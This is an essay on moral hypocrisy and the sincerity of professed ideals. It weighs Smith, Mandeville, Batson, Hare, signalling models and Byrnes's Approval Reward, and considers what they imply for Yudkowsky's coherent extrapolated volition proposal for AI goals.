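# Moral Hypocrisy and the Sincerity of People's Professed Ideals

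## Why it matters whether people mean their ideals

Most people profess moral ideals that they do not fully live up to. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over whether people want to be good and fail, or whether many of them mainly want to look good. The psychologist Daniel Batson used the term *moral hypocrisy* for the motive to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices of being moral. Its opposite, *moral integrity*, is the motive to be moral for its own sake. The difference matters most to anyone who means to act on other people's behalf, because they must choose between following the ideals people profess and following how people behave.

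Suppose Anna earns a comfortable salary and tells her friends that she wants to be generous. Last year she gave $40 to charity. Generosity is her *professed ideal*, meaning a standard she says she wants to live by, whether or not she does.

### Three explanations of Anna's $40

Anna may suffer from *weakness of will*, which means failing to act on a standard one sincerely holds. She decides that the money would do more good at a charity than spent on shoes, and then she buys the shoes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out the philosopher Donald Davidson's strict definition, in which a person intentionally does one thing while believing she could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered.

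Or generosity may be a *reputational ideal*, a standard she professes mainly because others approve of it. This doesn't make her a liar, because she may not know it about herself. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare described a simpler case, the "inverted-commas" use of words like "ought", in which someone says "I really ought to give more" and means only that most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say so. Anna's case could be less clear, since she may believe the value is her own.

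The remaining possibility is that she holds the ideal sincerely but wants other things more. In an example from the Encyclopedia, Jimmy picks a chocolate mousse over dry Wheaties, though he knows the cereal is healthier. Nobody finds this puzzling or accuses him of faking a concern for health. Sie (2015) argues in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* that much of moral life is like this. People weigh buying a silk blouse they don't need against making a donation, or wonder whether to invite over a neglected, difficult child they feel sorry for. Asked later, many will say they could have done better morally, but in Sie's view this doesn't show that they think they broke a moral rule.

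A *sincere ideal* is one that a person would want to live by even if nobody ever knew. By that definition, Anna's ideal is sincere if she fails to live by it because her will is weak or because paying her mortgage matters more to her. It is insincere only if she would give it up without other people's approval.

It can be hard, even in principle, to tell a weak will from an outweighed ideal. In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, Batson and Thompson (2001) describe "overpowered integrity", in which people set out to be moral but abandon the goal once they see what they would have to give up. They report evidence of both this and moral hypocrisy, from experiments that let people favour themselves in private. If Anna meant to give $2,000 but backed out at the payment page, perhaps she still judged the gift best and couldn't bring herself to make it, or perhaps the sight of the sum changed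 her judgment. The difference lies in what she thought at that moment, which her bank statement wouldn't show.

### Why the gap cannot decide

Hare thought that conduct does settle the matter. A judgment like "I ought to give" is meant to guide conduct, so it must entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?" That answer is a command to oneself, "Let me give." Hare held that nobody sincerely assents to a command addressed to herself unless she carries it out when the time comes and she is able to. So if Anna could give and doesn't, she does not really believe that she ought to. On this view, people's deeds infallibly reveal their principles.

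Hare's view leaves no room for weakness of will. He had to explain every apparent case either as a psychological inability to resist or as lip service. Both happen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants, but they do not seem to explain every case. People keep watching television when they judge that it is time to grade papers, even though they are able to stop. J. L. Austin gives a better example. At a college dinner with exactly one segment of ice cream per person, he imagines taking two, calmly and even with finesse, while perhaps going against his own principles. If that is possible, then Anna's $40 does not prove that she is insincere. Hare can still refuse to call anyone who fails to act "sincere", but that is a choice about how to use the word, and it does not explain what moves Anna.

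Another reason for caution is that acting on an ideal is harder than professing it. *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* (Kaiser and Wilson, 2019) builds on an old proposal by the psychologist Donald Campbell that the strength of an attitude shows in how much effort or sacrifice a person will accept for it. The paper's examples come from environmental protection: publicly acknowledging that humans cause climate change, voting for candidates with a green record, recycling cardboard and giving up meat. Some of these acts are harder than others, and someone with a real but moderate commitment will do only the easier ones.

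Kaiser and Wilson use a statistical tool called the Rasch model. In its basic form, the log-odds that a person performs an act equal the strength of the person's attitude minus the difficulty of the act. In an invented example, Anna's commitment to generosity is 1, the difficulty of professing it is −2, and the difficulty of giving away a tenth of her income is 3. She then has about a 95% chance of professing the ideal and about a 12% chance of giving the tenth. The same attitude can make her likely to praise generosity and unlikely to give that much, without any pretence. But the arithmetic would be the same if she moderately cared about her friends' good opinion instead, so the model can estimate how much she will do without identifying her motive.

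In 2009 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and a colleague, Joshua Rust, surveyed professors in five US states. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, against 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a rate not detectably different from those of the other two groups. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, Schwitzgebel (2018) conjectures that most people aim to be about as good as their peers and no better, which would explain this result. He imagines a professor, Max, who convinces himself in class that eating meat is wrong, then walks to the cafeteria and eats a cheeseburger. On this reading, Max believes what he taught and isn't weak-willed, because he never aimed to do better than his colleagues.

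Schwitzgebel claims some support for the conjecture, though not decisive support, and also mentions evidence that German-speaking philosophers may eat less meat than other people. Still, Max's case is a useful warning that approving of something may not be enough to make it an ideal. A person can think giving is good without wanting to be someone who gives. Anna at least says she wants to be someone who gives.

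### An AI that would take people at their word

If Anna's friends only want to know whether to ask her for a donation, her record is a decent guide and her motives hardly matter, but her motives matter a great deal to someone who wants to do what Anna would really want done for her.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered what goal to give a superintelligent AI. He did not trust any programmer to write down the right moral principles, so he proposed that the AI work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if we "had grown up farther together". The AI would act where the resulting wishes converge and support one another. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, where *extrapolation* means working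 out what a person would want after such improvements. More knowledge corrects factual mistakes, faster thought covers thinking longer and better, and growing up together brings in people's influence on each other. The AI should also extrapolate and interpret people's wishes in the way that they would wish.

The clause about "the people we wished we were" makes sincerity a practical question. It refers to the *wished-for self*, the person someone says, or would say on reflection, that they want to be. Yudkowsky includes it because he thinks everybody is inconsistent under reflection. All people would change parts of themselves, minor or major, if they could, and they sometimes want things that they do not want to want. An AI that served every present desire would also serve desires that people would disown. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes the "human", what people are, from the "humane",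 what people wish they were, and wants the extrapolation to capture both.

If Anna's ideal of generosity is sincere, an extrapolated Anna is more generous, and an AI that leans towards generosity on her behalf serves her well. If she professes generosity because her friends admire it, the clause may turn a remark made for their benefit into an instruction. The harm is small if this happens only with Anna, but CEV would draw on everyone, so the same error could be repeated across many people.

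The premise that people would change parts of themselves is very well supported in general, but less so for moral traits. *Do People's Desires to Change Their Personality Traits Vary With Age?* (2016) covered 6,800 adults aged 18 to 70, and at every age at least 78% wanted to increase in each of the "Big Five", the broad dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) had 800 people rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one, then asked 958 people who knew them well the same questions about them. Both groups expressed less desire for change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after the researchers controlled for how much of each trait a person already had. *What's In It for Me?*, a set of four preregistered studies in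 Britain, ruled out the explanation that people think moral traits are harder to change, and pointed instead to beliefs about how much moral improvement would reduce their well-being.

These results weaken the premise but do not refute it. Someone can value honesty above everything else and already feel honest enough. People protecting their reputations might well understate a wish to be more honest, since stating it admits some dishonesty. Still, the surveys do not show that the self people wish for is mainly a kinder one. Yudkowsky admitted that he had little evidence on this. In the 2004 essay, he called it unlikely that most of humanity has no yearning to be better, and labeled the intuition behind this "worthless reasoning".

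Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, replaces the old clause with the conditions that people know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or a better ability to modify themselves. Self-knowledge would help with Anna, who might discover that she had been performing for her friends. Self-control brings the difficulty back, because somebody must decide which part of her gets to control the rest. The restatement raises this question and leaves it open. It also reserves CEV for a later AI, since the goal is too complicated for a first attempt.

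### Hanson and Yudkowsky, July 2003

Ten months before Yudkowsky published CEV, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, raised the objection with him on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology.

Yudkowsky argued that if you asked people what mattered most to them and what kind of person they wanted to be, they would say that altruism was the most important part of them, and he saw no reason for a friend to contradict them. He wrote that the deliberating part of a person may be weak at times but is "ultimately in charge", or is at least the place to look for the person one is trying to help. Hanson (2003) replied in *Re: Why Does Self-Discovery Require a Journey?* that most people care much more about appearing moral than about being moral, and called the question of which part to count as the real person "the heart of our dispute".

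Yudkowsky and Hanson exchanged a little evidence. Yudkowsky pointed out that people die saving unrelated children. Hanson replied that this is rare, and rarer still when the rescuers know that they will die and win no approval for it. Yudkowsky also argued that most people, if they deliberately chose between status and the good of the tribe, would choose the tribe or feel guilty for not doing so, and that this guilt shows what they want on reflection. Hanson agreed that people would feel guilty but doubted that the guilt shows this. His doubt seems fair, since a person who fears disapproval could feel guilty too.

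Hanson claimed that people's belief that they want to do good is "relatively isolated and ineffectual". In Hanson's view, it shapes what people say and some of the actions by which others judge them, but little else. Hanson called this a reading of the data and named researchers on self-deception, but gave no figures in the message.

This debate involves two disagreements. The first is whether to help Anna pursue the ideals she talks about or the preferences her spending suggests, and no experiment will settle that. Hanson remarked that naming anyone's "real" preferences involves an element of definition or choice, and that if Yudkowsky simply declared the answer, there was little left to discuss. The second disagreement is about cause and effect. If Hanson is right, ideals should lose most of their influence on behaviour when other people cannot find out, and researchers can check whether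 they do.

In *The End of Hypocrisy?*, Hanson (2003) asked how far humans or their descendants might reduce their hypocrisy, whether they would do so by moving towards their current ideals or their current actions, and whether the change would be good. Hanson considered three routes. The first, preaching, has been tried for a long time, and self-deception seems to withstand it. The second, greater transparency, up to seeing one another's thoughts, would add social pressure, which might increase hypocrisy on some issues. The third was a more "totalitarian democracy", in which more kinds of behaviour are dictated by vote. A single vote has almost no personal consequences beyond its effect on the voter's self-image, so people vote for their ideals, and extending what votes control would give those ideals more influence over behaviour.

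A hypocrite can become consistent by living up to the ideal or by dropping it, and the choice between these is what bears on CEV. The clause about the people we wished we were strongly favours living up to the ideal. Hanson gave a reason to hesitate that applies even when people completely mean their ideals. Ideals vary more from person to person than actions do, and some people's ideals are racial purity, uncompromising revenge on old enemies, or a natural world without humans.

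### From a standard to a decision

To judge whether Anna means it, we first need a standard for what counts as meaning it. Asking whether she would want this if nobody ever knew doesn't settle the matter, because she would still know, and the wish to see oneself as good (the *self-image motive*) needs no audience. We also need the strongest account of why people would profess ideals they do not hold, and of how they could be *signalling* (acting or speaking so that others infer something good about their character) without noticing. We can then interpret the tests. Researchers have given people a chance to cheat in private or a quiet way out of a request, watched what they do after a good deed, and varied *observability*, or how far others can see what someone does. Each test can mislead in its own way, and a result from one culture may need adjusting before it applies in another, so the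 evidence about any one person has to come from several tests together. If some ideals turn out to rest on reputation, we would still have to decide whether people should keep them and whether an AI that extrapolates their wishes should give those ideals any weight.

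## What makes an ideal sincere: wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

Suppose Anna finally gives the $2,000 anonymously and tells nobody, and for weeks afterwards she feels quietly pleased with herself. She can't have done it for her friends' approval, but she may have done it for that private pleasure, in which case it is less clear that she cares about generosity.

Adam Smith held in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people want both to be praised and to be *praiseworthy*, which means deserving praise even if nobody ever gives it. These two desires are easy to confuse. If Smith is right, we can judge Anna's sincerity by whether she would settle for unearned praise, from others or from herself.

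### Praise and praiseworthiness

In Smith's account, the wish to be praiseworthy begins with admiration for other people. Anna admires a colleague who gives away a lot of money, and she wants to be like her. To find out whether she is, she has to look at her own conduct as an *impartial spectator* would. This is Smith's term for an imagined observer who knows what she did and why, and has no stake in the verdict. If her conduct looks good from that point of view, she approves of herself, and praise from real people then confirms her opinion. Smith concludes that the love of praise derives largely from the love of praiseworthiness, whereas a cynic would expect the reverse.

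Smith's evidence comes from cases of undeserved praise. When people applaud us for something we did not do, or for motives that had no influence on us, Smith says that they applaud "not us, but another person". If Anna's friends credit her with someone else's donation, their praise ought to embarrass her, because it reminds her of what she has not done. Smith compares such praise to compliments on the complexion of a woman who is wearing make-up. He knew that some people enjoy it anyway, like the liar who impresses others with adventures he never had. He explains that the liar sees himself as the people he has fooled see him, and ignores what he knows. Smith calls this vanity and thinks that only weak and superficial people can take much delight in praise they don't deserve.

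Deserving praise can be a real comfort even when no one gives it. A person who has acted well and received no credit can imagine the approval that others would give if they knew the facts, and can share in it. Guilt works the same way. Someone certain that nobody will ever discover their crime still feels much of the shame that discovery would bring, and Smith mentions criminals who confessed after escaping all suspicion.

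These are one observer's impressions, and Smith doesn't say how common each type of person is. He says that the wish to deserve approval is stronger than the wish to receive it "in every well-formed mind", which lets him dismiss any counterexample as a badly formed mind. Later in the chapter, he admits that very few people are satisfied with privately knowing that they have acted well unless others acknowledge it too.

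Smith also doesn't think that caring about other people's opinions is a sign of insincerity. The less sure people are of their own judgment, the more they care what others think. Racine stopped writing for the stage after *Phèdre* was poorly received, while the two best mathematicians Smith knew seemed untroubled when the public neglected their work. A poet can never be certain that a poem is good in the way a mathematician can be certain of a proven result. Anna's position is closer to the poet's. She has no proof that she is generous, so her friends' opinion gives her some evidence.

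Smith offers a way to tell whether someone wants praise as evidence or for its own sake. A man who bribes all the judges may win his lawsuit, but he can't learn from the verdict whether he was in the right. If he had only wanted to know that, he would never have bribed them. Similarly, if Anna wants her friends' opinion as evidence, she has no reason to mislead them. If she tells them that last year's $40 was $400, she wants the praise itself. Most people probably want both. Smith says that when the two motives mix, the person often doesn't know how much each contributed, and other people almost never do.

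False blame is harder for Smith to explain. If people mainly want to deserve approval, an innocent person should be able to shrug off a false accusation, and Smith concedes that even very steady people cannot. His example is Jean Calas, an innocent man whom a court in Toulouse condemned to death for murdering his son. At the end, Calas seemed more distressed by the disgrace than by the cruelty of the punishment. Smith attributes this partly to pain being sharper than pleasure, and partly to the fact that nobody knows perfectly what he is capable of doing, so other people's distrust strengthens a doubt he already has. Whether or not Smith is right, someone's distress at an accusation does not show that they care only about their reputation.

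### Smith's reply to Mandeville

Smith was arguing against Bernard Mandeville, a physician whose book *The Fable of the Bees* reduced virtue to vanity. As Smith reports the argument, people naturally care much more about their own happiness than about anyone else's, so they cannot really prefer another person's good to their own. When they seem to, they expect praise that will please them more than whatever they gave up. They also persuade themselves that they acted unselfishly, since otherwise even they would not think the act deserved praise. By this argument, Anna's anonymous gift is as selfish as a public one, because she praises herself for it.

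Smith replied to Mandeville in the chapter *Of Licentious Systems*. He left aside whether good deeds are free of self-love, because he thought self-love could itself be a virtuous motive, and argued only that Mandeville had given one name to different desires. People who love virtue want to be worthy of honour. People who love "true glory" want to receive honour by deserving it. Vain people want praise for trivial things or for things they know they did not do, or they want constant, noisy displays of praise.

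These desires show in how people behave. Someone who wants only the esteem he has earned is easily satisfied and does not suspect others of withholding it. A vain person is never satisfied, because he is secretly aware of wanting more than he deserves. Mandeville calls all these desires vanity because they all refer in some way to what other people think or ought to think. Smith thinks the central fallacy of Mandeville's book is treating a passion as wholly vicious if it is vicious in any degree. Mandeville reasons the same way about luxury, which for him includes anything beyond bare necessity, even a clean shirt.

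Smith's reply answers the claim that virtue is nothing but vanity. Wanting to have earned something is different from wanting to have it, and the man who bribes his judges shows that the two can lead to different acts. The reply is much weaker against a more modest version of Mandeville's claim, that vanity moves most people most of the time. That version is close to the claim Hanson put to Yudkowsky, and it depends on how common vanity is, which Smith had no data on.

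Smith also concedes that even a person who loves virtue for its own sake, and cares little about what people actually think of him, is delighted by the thought of what they should think. He says Mandeville's system could not have convinced so many readers if it had not "bordered upon the truth". He compares Mandeville to someone describing our own parish, who has to get some things right to be believed, whereas a traveller can invent whatever he likes about a distant country.

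### An audience that isn't there

If the lover of virtue enjoys the approval of an imagined observer, Anna may still be performing for that observer when she is alone.

Much of the case for this view comes from Smith's own chapter. He compares private self-approval to the motive of people who died for fame they would never enjoy, and sees "no great difference" between praise that arrives after death and praise that would arrive if the world knew the facts. But people who want fame after death still want fame. Smith also says that the person judges himself by rules he has found other people generally like, and that he has acquired a habit of connecting such conduct with applause. The impartial spectator therefore looks like something Anna has assembled from the real spectators in her life. Had she grown up among people who admired thrift, her inner observer might disapprove of the $2,000.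 Smith even admits that the inner judge hesitates when everyone else condemns us, which an independent standard should not do.

The opposing argument is that Anna can win this observer's approval only by being generous, for reasons that he would respect, because he knows everything she did and why. If only real generosity will satisfy her desire, it is hard to see what the desire lacks. She may also be using the observer to judge her conduct rather than trying to please him, as a mathematician might imagine a hostile referee because she wants her proof to hold. This fits Smith's order of explanation, since Anna admired generosity in her colleague before she thought about being admired for it herself. The hesitation doesn't prove that approval was all that mattered. People who want to get a sum right can also lose confidence in their answer when a whole room disagrees with them.

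The case for sincerity seems the better one, provided that only relevant reasons can change the inner observer's verdict. Suppose Anna moves to a city where her new friends admire thrift. If her observer soon admires thrift too, though she has learned nothing new about giving, her ideal depended on her friends. The ideal is hers if the observer still approves of giving, or changes his mind only for a relevant reason, such as evidence that the charity wastes its money. It doesn't matter that she first learned the ideal from other people, because everyone learns their ideals from somebody.

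### Byrnes's Approval Reward

The sceptical view now has a proposed mechanism in the brain. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 2*, starts from the idea that the brain has built-in reward signals, which make eating when hungry feel good and injury feel bad. Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make AI safe, proposes that one of these signals is *Approval Reward*. It makes Anna feel good when her friends, or people she admires, seem to approve of her or what she is doing, and bad when they seem to disapprove. The signal is strongest when the other person is present and paying attention, but Anna can get a weaker form of the feeling by imagining her friends hearing about the gift, even if they never will. Byrnes identifies this feeling with pride, and would not be surprised if a typical person sought it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

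Byrnes uses the idea to explain how people form a picture of themselves. A person might like both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If her friends admire the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, she will probably come to see walking as what she really wants and reading as a lapse. Among bookish friends, it would be the other way round. According to Byrnes, this happens because thinking about oneself partly means picturing oneself from outside, so these thoughts feel good or bad depending on how admirable the conduct would look. He adds that this sorting of desires predicts what people use their willpower for and how they would change themselves if they could.

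In a later essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says more bluntly that the desires people endorse as truly theirs are, by and large, the ones that would impress their friends and idols. If so, the phrase "the people we wished we were" in Yudkowsky's proposal would mostly refer to desires that social approval had selected. But Byrnes's account conflicts with Hanson's description of the wish to do good as isolated and ineffectual, because in Byrnes's model approved desires direct a great deal of effort.

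Byrnes expects Approval Reward to discourage people from breaking a norm even when they are sure nobody will find out, at least in the short term. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider cannot escape does not immediately remove the fear. But he also gives reasons to expect people to break norms when they are confident of getting away with it. A person who behaves well once in secret may therefore be acting on a habit formed while others were watching, and the habit might not last.

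The evidence for all this is thin. The academic version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), combines existing findings about several brain regions into a theoretical sketch of how such instincts could work. Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, scientists have not yet identified some of the neuron groups the theory depends on. For the psychology, he relies heavily on introspection and everyday observation. For example, he noticed that when someone important to him compliments a blog post, he wants to reread it at once, and he concluded that he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. He also argues that weak Approval Reward would explain why sociopaths can seek pity without finding any downside in it.

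Other theories could explain the same observations. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a dedicated mental system that people use to learn the rules around them, follow them and punish those who break them. It also discusses whether the motivation to follow a norm is psychologically basic. If it is, Anna could keep a promise in secret without imagining any applause.

Smith and Byrnes describe nearly the same inner experience but disagree about whose opinion counts. Smith's spectator is impartial, whereas Byrnes's Approval Reward gives most weight to friends and idols, which is why, in Byrnes's example, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Anna's move to the thrifty city would distinguish the two accounts, because Byrnes's theory predicts that her sense of who she wants to be will tend to follow her new friends.

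### Why an honest confession is not enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in the essay *On sincerity* that accurate introspection is not enough to make someone sincere. On this view, Anna might truthfully admit that she gives partly because she likes people to think her generous, but the admission would not make her giving sincere. Carlsmith uses his own writing as an example. He can see clearly that egoism is one of his motives, but seeing it doesn't remove the motive, make the writing sincere, or stop the motive from distorting what he does.

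Carlsmith's first attempt at defining sincerity is "actually trying to do what you have most reason to do". This requires really trying to find out what one should do and being ready to act on the answer. He illustrates it with the question "Should I be vegan?" A meat-eater can ask it while making sure never to reach an unwelcome answer. A vegan who has spent years making sacrifices and telling other people about it can do the same. Neither is willing to let the answer change anything. By this standard, Anna could report her motives perfectly and still be insincere about generosity if she never lets herself ask how much she ought to give.

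Carlsmith also shows how someone can pretend without an audience. He imagines a man who goes to live alone in the mountains and tells himself that he is seeking ultimate truth, when he is really embarrassed about not finding a job or likes the idea of being a monk. His pretense is an example of the self-image motive.

Carlsmith thinks that much of what matters in sincerity survives weakness of will when someone regrets failing and would press a button to strengthen her will if she could. He contrasts her with people who cheerfully say that they know they are doing wrong but are just selfish. Their tone is suspiciously casual, and they would not talk that way about wrongs that other people punish. If Anna says with a laugh that she is terrible about charity, she may be repeating what her friends expect to hear.

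A variation on Carlsmith's button separates the self-image motive from the wish to deserve praise. Suppose Anna could either become generous but always believe she was mean, or stay as she is and always believe she was generous. She should choose the second if she wants only to think well of herself, and the first if she wants to deserve praise, even though it would bring her no satisfaction. People face milder versions of this choice whenever they decide whether to learn something uncomfortable. For example, Anna might have the chance to read an evaluation of the charity she supports. In Smith's terms, she would be bribing the judge within if she left it unread to protect a flattering picture of herself.

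Carlsmith, like Smith, appeals to an imagined audience. In what he calls armchair speculation, he suggests that we often try to arrange our motives so that some idealized group of peers, or God, would find them defensible, and that the relief of being sincere comes from no longer upsetting this imagined "tribe". He also warns that sincerity does not make an aim good. His example is Robespierre, known as "The Incorruptible", who seems to have fallen into several of the dangers close to sincerity.

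### Can a wish to look moral be part of being moral?

Sie objects to setting the wish to appear good against the wish to be good, as the discussion has done so far. She disputes Batson's claim to have found moral hypocrisy in experiments where most people privately gave themselves the better of two tasks. In her view, Batson assumes that people act truly morally only when they follow a principle they have affirmed beforehand, and that they can easily say which principle applies.

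Sie disputes both assumptions. People learn morality largely through practice, much as they learn to take part in traffic, and they respond to many reasons they could not list if asked. It is also not obvious which principles apply. In one of her examples, two people kneel at the same moment to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries, and both see an expensive-looking bracelet within reach. It would be awkward for either to grab it, because neither can deny that the other has an equal claim. If only one of them is there when the bracelet comes into view, a person who arrives a moment later has no such claim. Offering to toss a coin would then be kind but not required. Sie thinks Batson's participants were in a similarly ambiguous position, so keeping the better task did not clearly violate a principle they held.

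On her account, the wish to appear moral plays a useful role in moral agency. People act on mixed motives and rarely have time to think them through. Because they care about appearing moral, a principle someone has just stated can outweigh their other concerns. But the same concern leads some people to deceive themselves about why they acted.

Sie is right that a wish to look good does not rule out real moral motives, and Smith would have agreed. But her argument defends people as moral agents. It does not show that any particular ideal of theirs is sincere, and in one respect it makes sincerity harder to establish. She concludes that people care so much about appearing moral that a principle can sway them even if they would reject it on reflection. If so, Anna might profess a principle, and even act on it for a while, only because someone presented it to her as the moral one. An observer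 would need to know whether she still accepts it after thinking it over.

### What each motive predicts

Anna may hold her ideal of generosity because she wants praise, a good opinion of herself, to deserve praise, or the good itself, which here means that the people she helps are better off. The last two motives usually lead to the same acts, and Smith hardly separates them. They would favor different acts if Anna could do more good by quietly persuading a richer friend to give, but would earn less credit for that than for giving the money herself. Either of these two motives would make her ideal sincere, while a wish for praise would make it reputational. Wanting a good opinion of herself is harder to classify, because it depends on whether she would be satisfied with a comfortable belief that she is generous, even if it were false.

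The table shows what to expect from each motive alone, when giving is costly and Anna has had time to lose the habit of feeling watched. Real people mix these motives, so a single result will usually fit more than one row.

| What Anna wants | When the act is public | When the act is secret | When she receives praise she has not earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Gives, preferably in ways that people notice | Keeps the money | Enjoys it and worries only about exposure |
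| A good opinion of herself | Gives, and takes the praise as proof that she is generous | Gives if keeping the money would make her feel mean, but welcomes an excuse not to | Enjoys it if she can half believe it, and avoids reminders of the truth |
| To deserve praise | Gives, and values praise most when she is unsure of herself | Gives about as much as in public | Feels uncomfortable and corrects the mistake |
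| The good itself | Gives where it helps most, whether or not that looks impressive | Gives about as much as in public, unless a public gift would encourage others | Cares little about it for her own sake, and corrects it if the mistake could do harm |

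## Why people might profess ideals they do not hold

Anna benefits from telling her friends that she wants to be generous, even in a year when she gives $40. They may trust her with the money for a shared holiday, recommend her for a job or forgive a late repayment. This suggests that people may profess ideals for such benefits, and live up to those ideals only as far as they must to keep being believed, rather than wanting to be good and failing. If that is true of Anna, she isn't failing to give $2,000, because she was never trying to. The theory also has to explain why she doesn't notice that she isn't trying.

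### From trust to self-deception

Ben needs someone to look after the holiday money. He can't see who is honest, but he has noticed that honest people often speak warmly of honesty, so he treats such talk as a signal and prefers someone who speaks that way.

Once Ben rewards moral talk, a thief has as much reason to use it as an honest person. Both can do so easily, so Ben soon learns nothing from it. A signal stays informative only if it is harder for fakes to send than for the people it truly describes. Giving away $2,000 meets this condition fairly well, unlike saying "I'd love to give more," because someone who doesn't care about the charity will find the money harder to part with.

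People still believe one another's professions, perhaps because liars tend to give themselves away. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers built a theory of self-deception on this idea in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals often deceive one another, natural selection favours those that can detect deception. That in turn favours deceivers that hide some of their motives from themselves and so can't reveal them. If Anna believes that she wants to be generous, she doesn't have to hide any nervousness or keep track of a lie. She also has an excuse if her friends discover that she doesn't, since people forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie.

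This would explain how a reputational ideal could feel just like a sincere one. But the theory depends on people being able to spot lies, and in experiments they are bad at it. In Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review, their accuracy was about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Defenders of Trivers reply that most of these experiments involve strangers with little at stake, whereas Anna's friends have known her for years and can ask awkward questions. That seems reasonable, but this research still gives the theory little direct support.

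### Bénabou and Tirole's model

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, built an economic model in which people care about a good cause and about their image at the same time. Leaving out material rewards, the value to Anna of giving an amount *a* is:

value = v × a − C(a) + x × γ × E(v | a)

This is intrinsic benefit, minus cost, plus image gain. Here *v* is how much Anna values giving for its own sake, and C(a) is what the gift costs her. E(v | a) is other people's best estimate of *v* after seeing the gift, and γ (gamma) is how much she wants that estimate to be high. Observability, *x*, covers the chance that others see the act, the number who hear about it and how long the record lasts. If *x* is zero, there is no image gain, and Anna gives only what she would give for her own reasons.

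Suppose each further dollar hurts more than the last, so that C(a) = ka²/2, and suppose for now that everyone has the same γ. Anna keeps giving until the cost of the next dollar, ka, equals v plus whatever that dollar adds to her image. Her friends know how much people care about image, so they can allow for it and work out v exactly. In the solution, each extra dollar raises their estimate of v by k, which makes the image gain xγk. Setting ka equal to v + xγk and dividing by k gives:

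a = v/k + xγ

Everyone gives xγ more than they would in secret, and nobody is misled about how generous the others are. Anna still has to give the extra amount, because otherwise her friends would think she is less generous than she is.

Some people care about their image far more than others do. Suppose Anna and Ben each give $40 to a charity in public. In secret, Anna would have given $30 and Ben $5, because they gave the rest to look good. Anyone who sees only the two gifts will think equally well of both donors. Publicity therefore encourages giving, but observers who know that people differ in this way will treat a gift as weaker evidence of the donor's motive the more conspicuous it is.

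This fits with people's admiration for anonymous donors. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which such donors typically made up less than 1% of the total. But many of the others probably gave their names just because a form asked for them, rather than to gain recognition.

The model also predicts that a reward can reduce giving, since a paid good deed is weaker evidence of a person's character. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could pass the $7 on to a cancer charity. The corresponding figures for men were 28%, 37% and 33%. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women care more than men about seeming compassionate, to others or to themselves. The pattern fits their model, but each group had only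 about 40 people on average, and some women may have disliked taking money for something they wanted to give.

In some outcomes of the signalling model in Spiro and Hallman's *A Theory of Hypocrisy* (2022), the people whom society would most revere and those it would most despise both follow the norm, while others don't. Everyone knows that the best-behaved people include both kinds, but nobody can tell them apart. If anything like this happens in real life, very good public conduct may be a poor guide to sincerity.

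### When the audience is oneself

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed that people also send signals to themselves. In their model, a choice brings ordinary benefits and also *diagnostic utility*, the pleasure or pain of what it reveals about the person choosing. Suppose Anna doesn't fully know how generous she is. If she gives $20 to an online appeal late at night, she gets some welcome evidence that she is generous. But if she gave in order to feel generous, the gift should be weaker evidence. Bodner and Prelec considered both people who ignore this motive when they interpret their own good deeds and people who allow for it.

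Bénabou and Tirole get a similar result by assuming that people remember what they did more easily than why they did it. A year later, Anna may recall giving the $20, forget how she felt, and conclude that she is the kind of person who gives. The equation stays the same, except that x now depends on how likely she is to forget her real motives. Hiding the gift from her friends does not reduce this x to zero, so the self-image motive can remain even when she gives in secret.

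Bénabou and Tirole cite an anonymous transport survey of about 1,300 people that may show people professing ideals they do not hold. Respondents put environmental performance near the top of what mattered to them in a car, and social status near the bottom. When asked what their neighbours or average compatriots really cared about, they dramatically reversed the order. The two rankings can't both be right about most people, and car dealers' answers fell in between, which suggests that respondents were both flattering themselves and too cynical about their neighbours.

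### Hanson's press secretary

Hanson goes further than Bénabou and Tirole, who leave open how large v is. In the blog post *More On Evolved Values*, he proposes that, to a first approximation, the conscious mind is a "press secretary" that chooses words to make a good impression while the rest of the mind makes the decisions. Professed values also show which groups a person supports, so he expects members of different coalitions to profess different ones. The gap between words and decisions can't grow too wide, because people who can watch someone's decisions closely can more easily accuse that person of hypocrisy.

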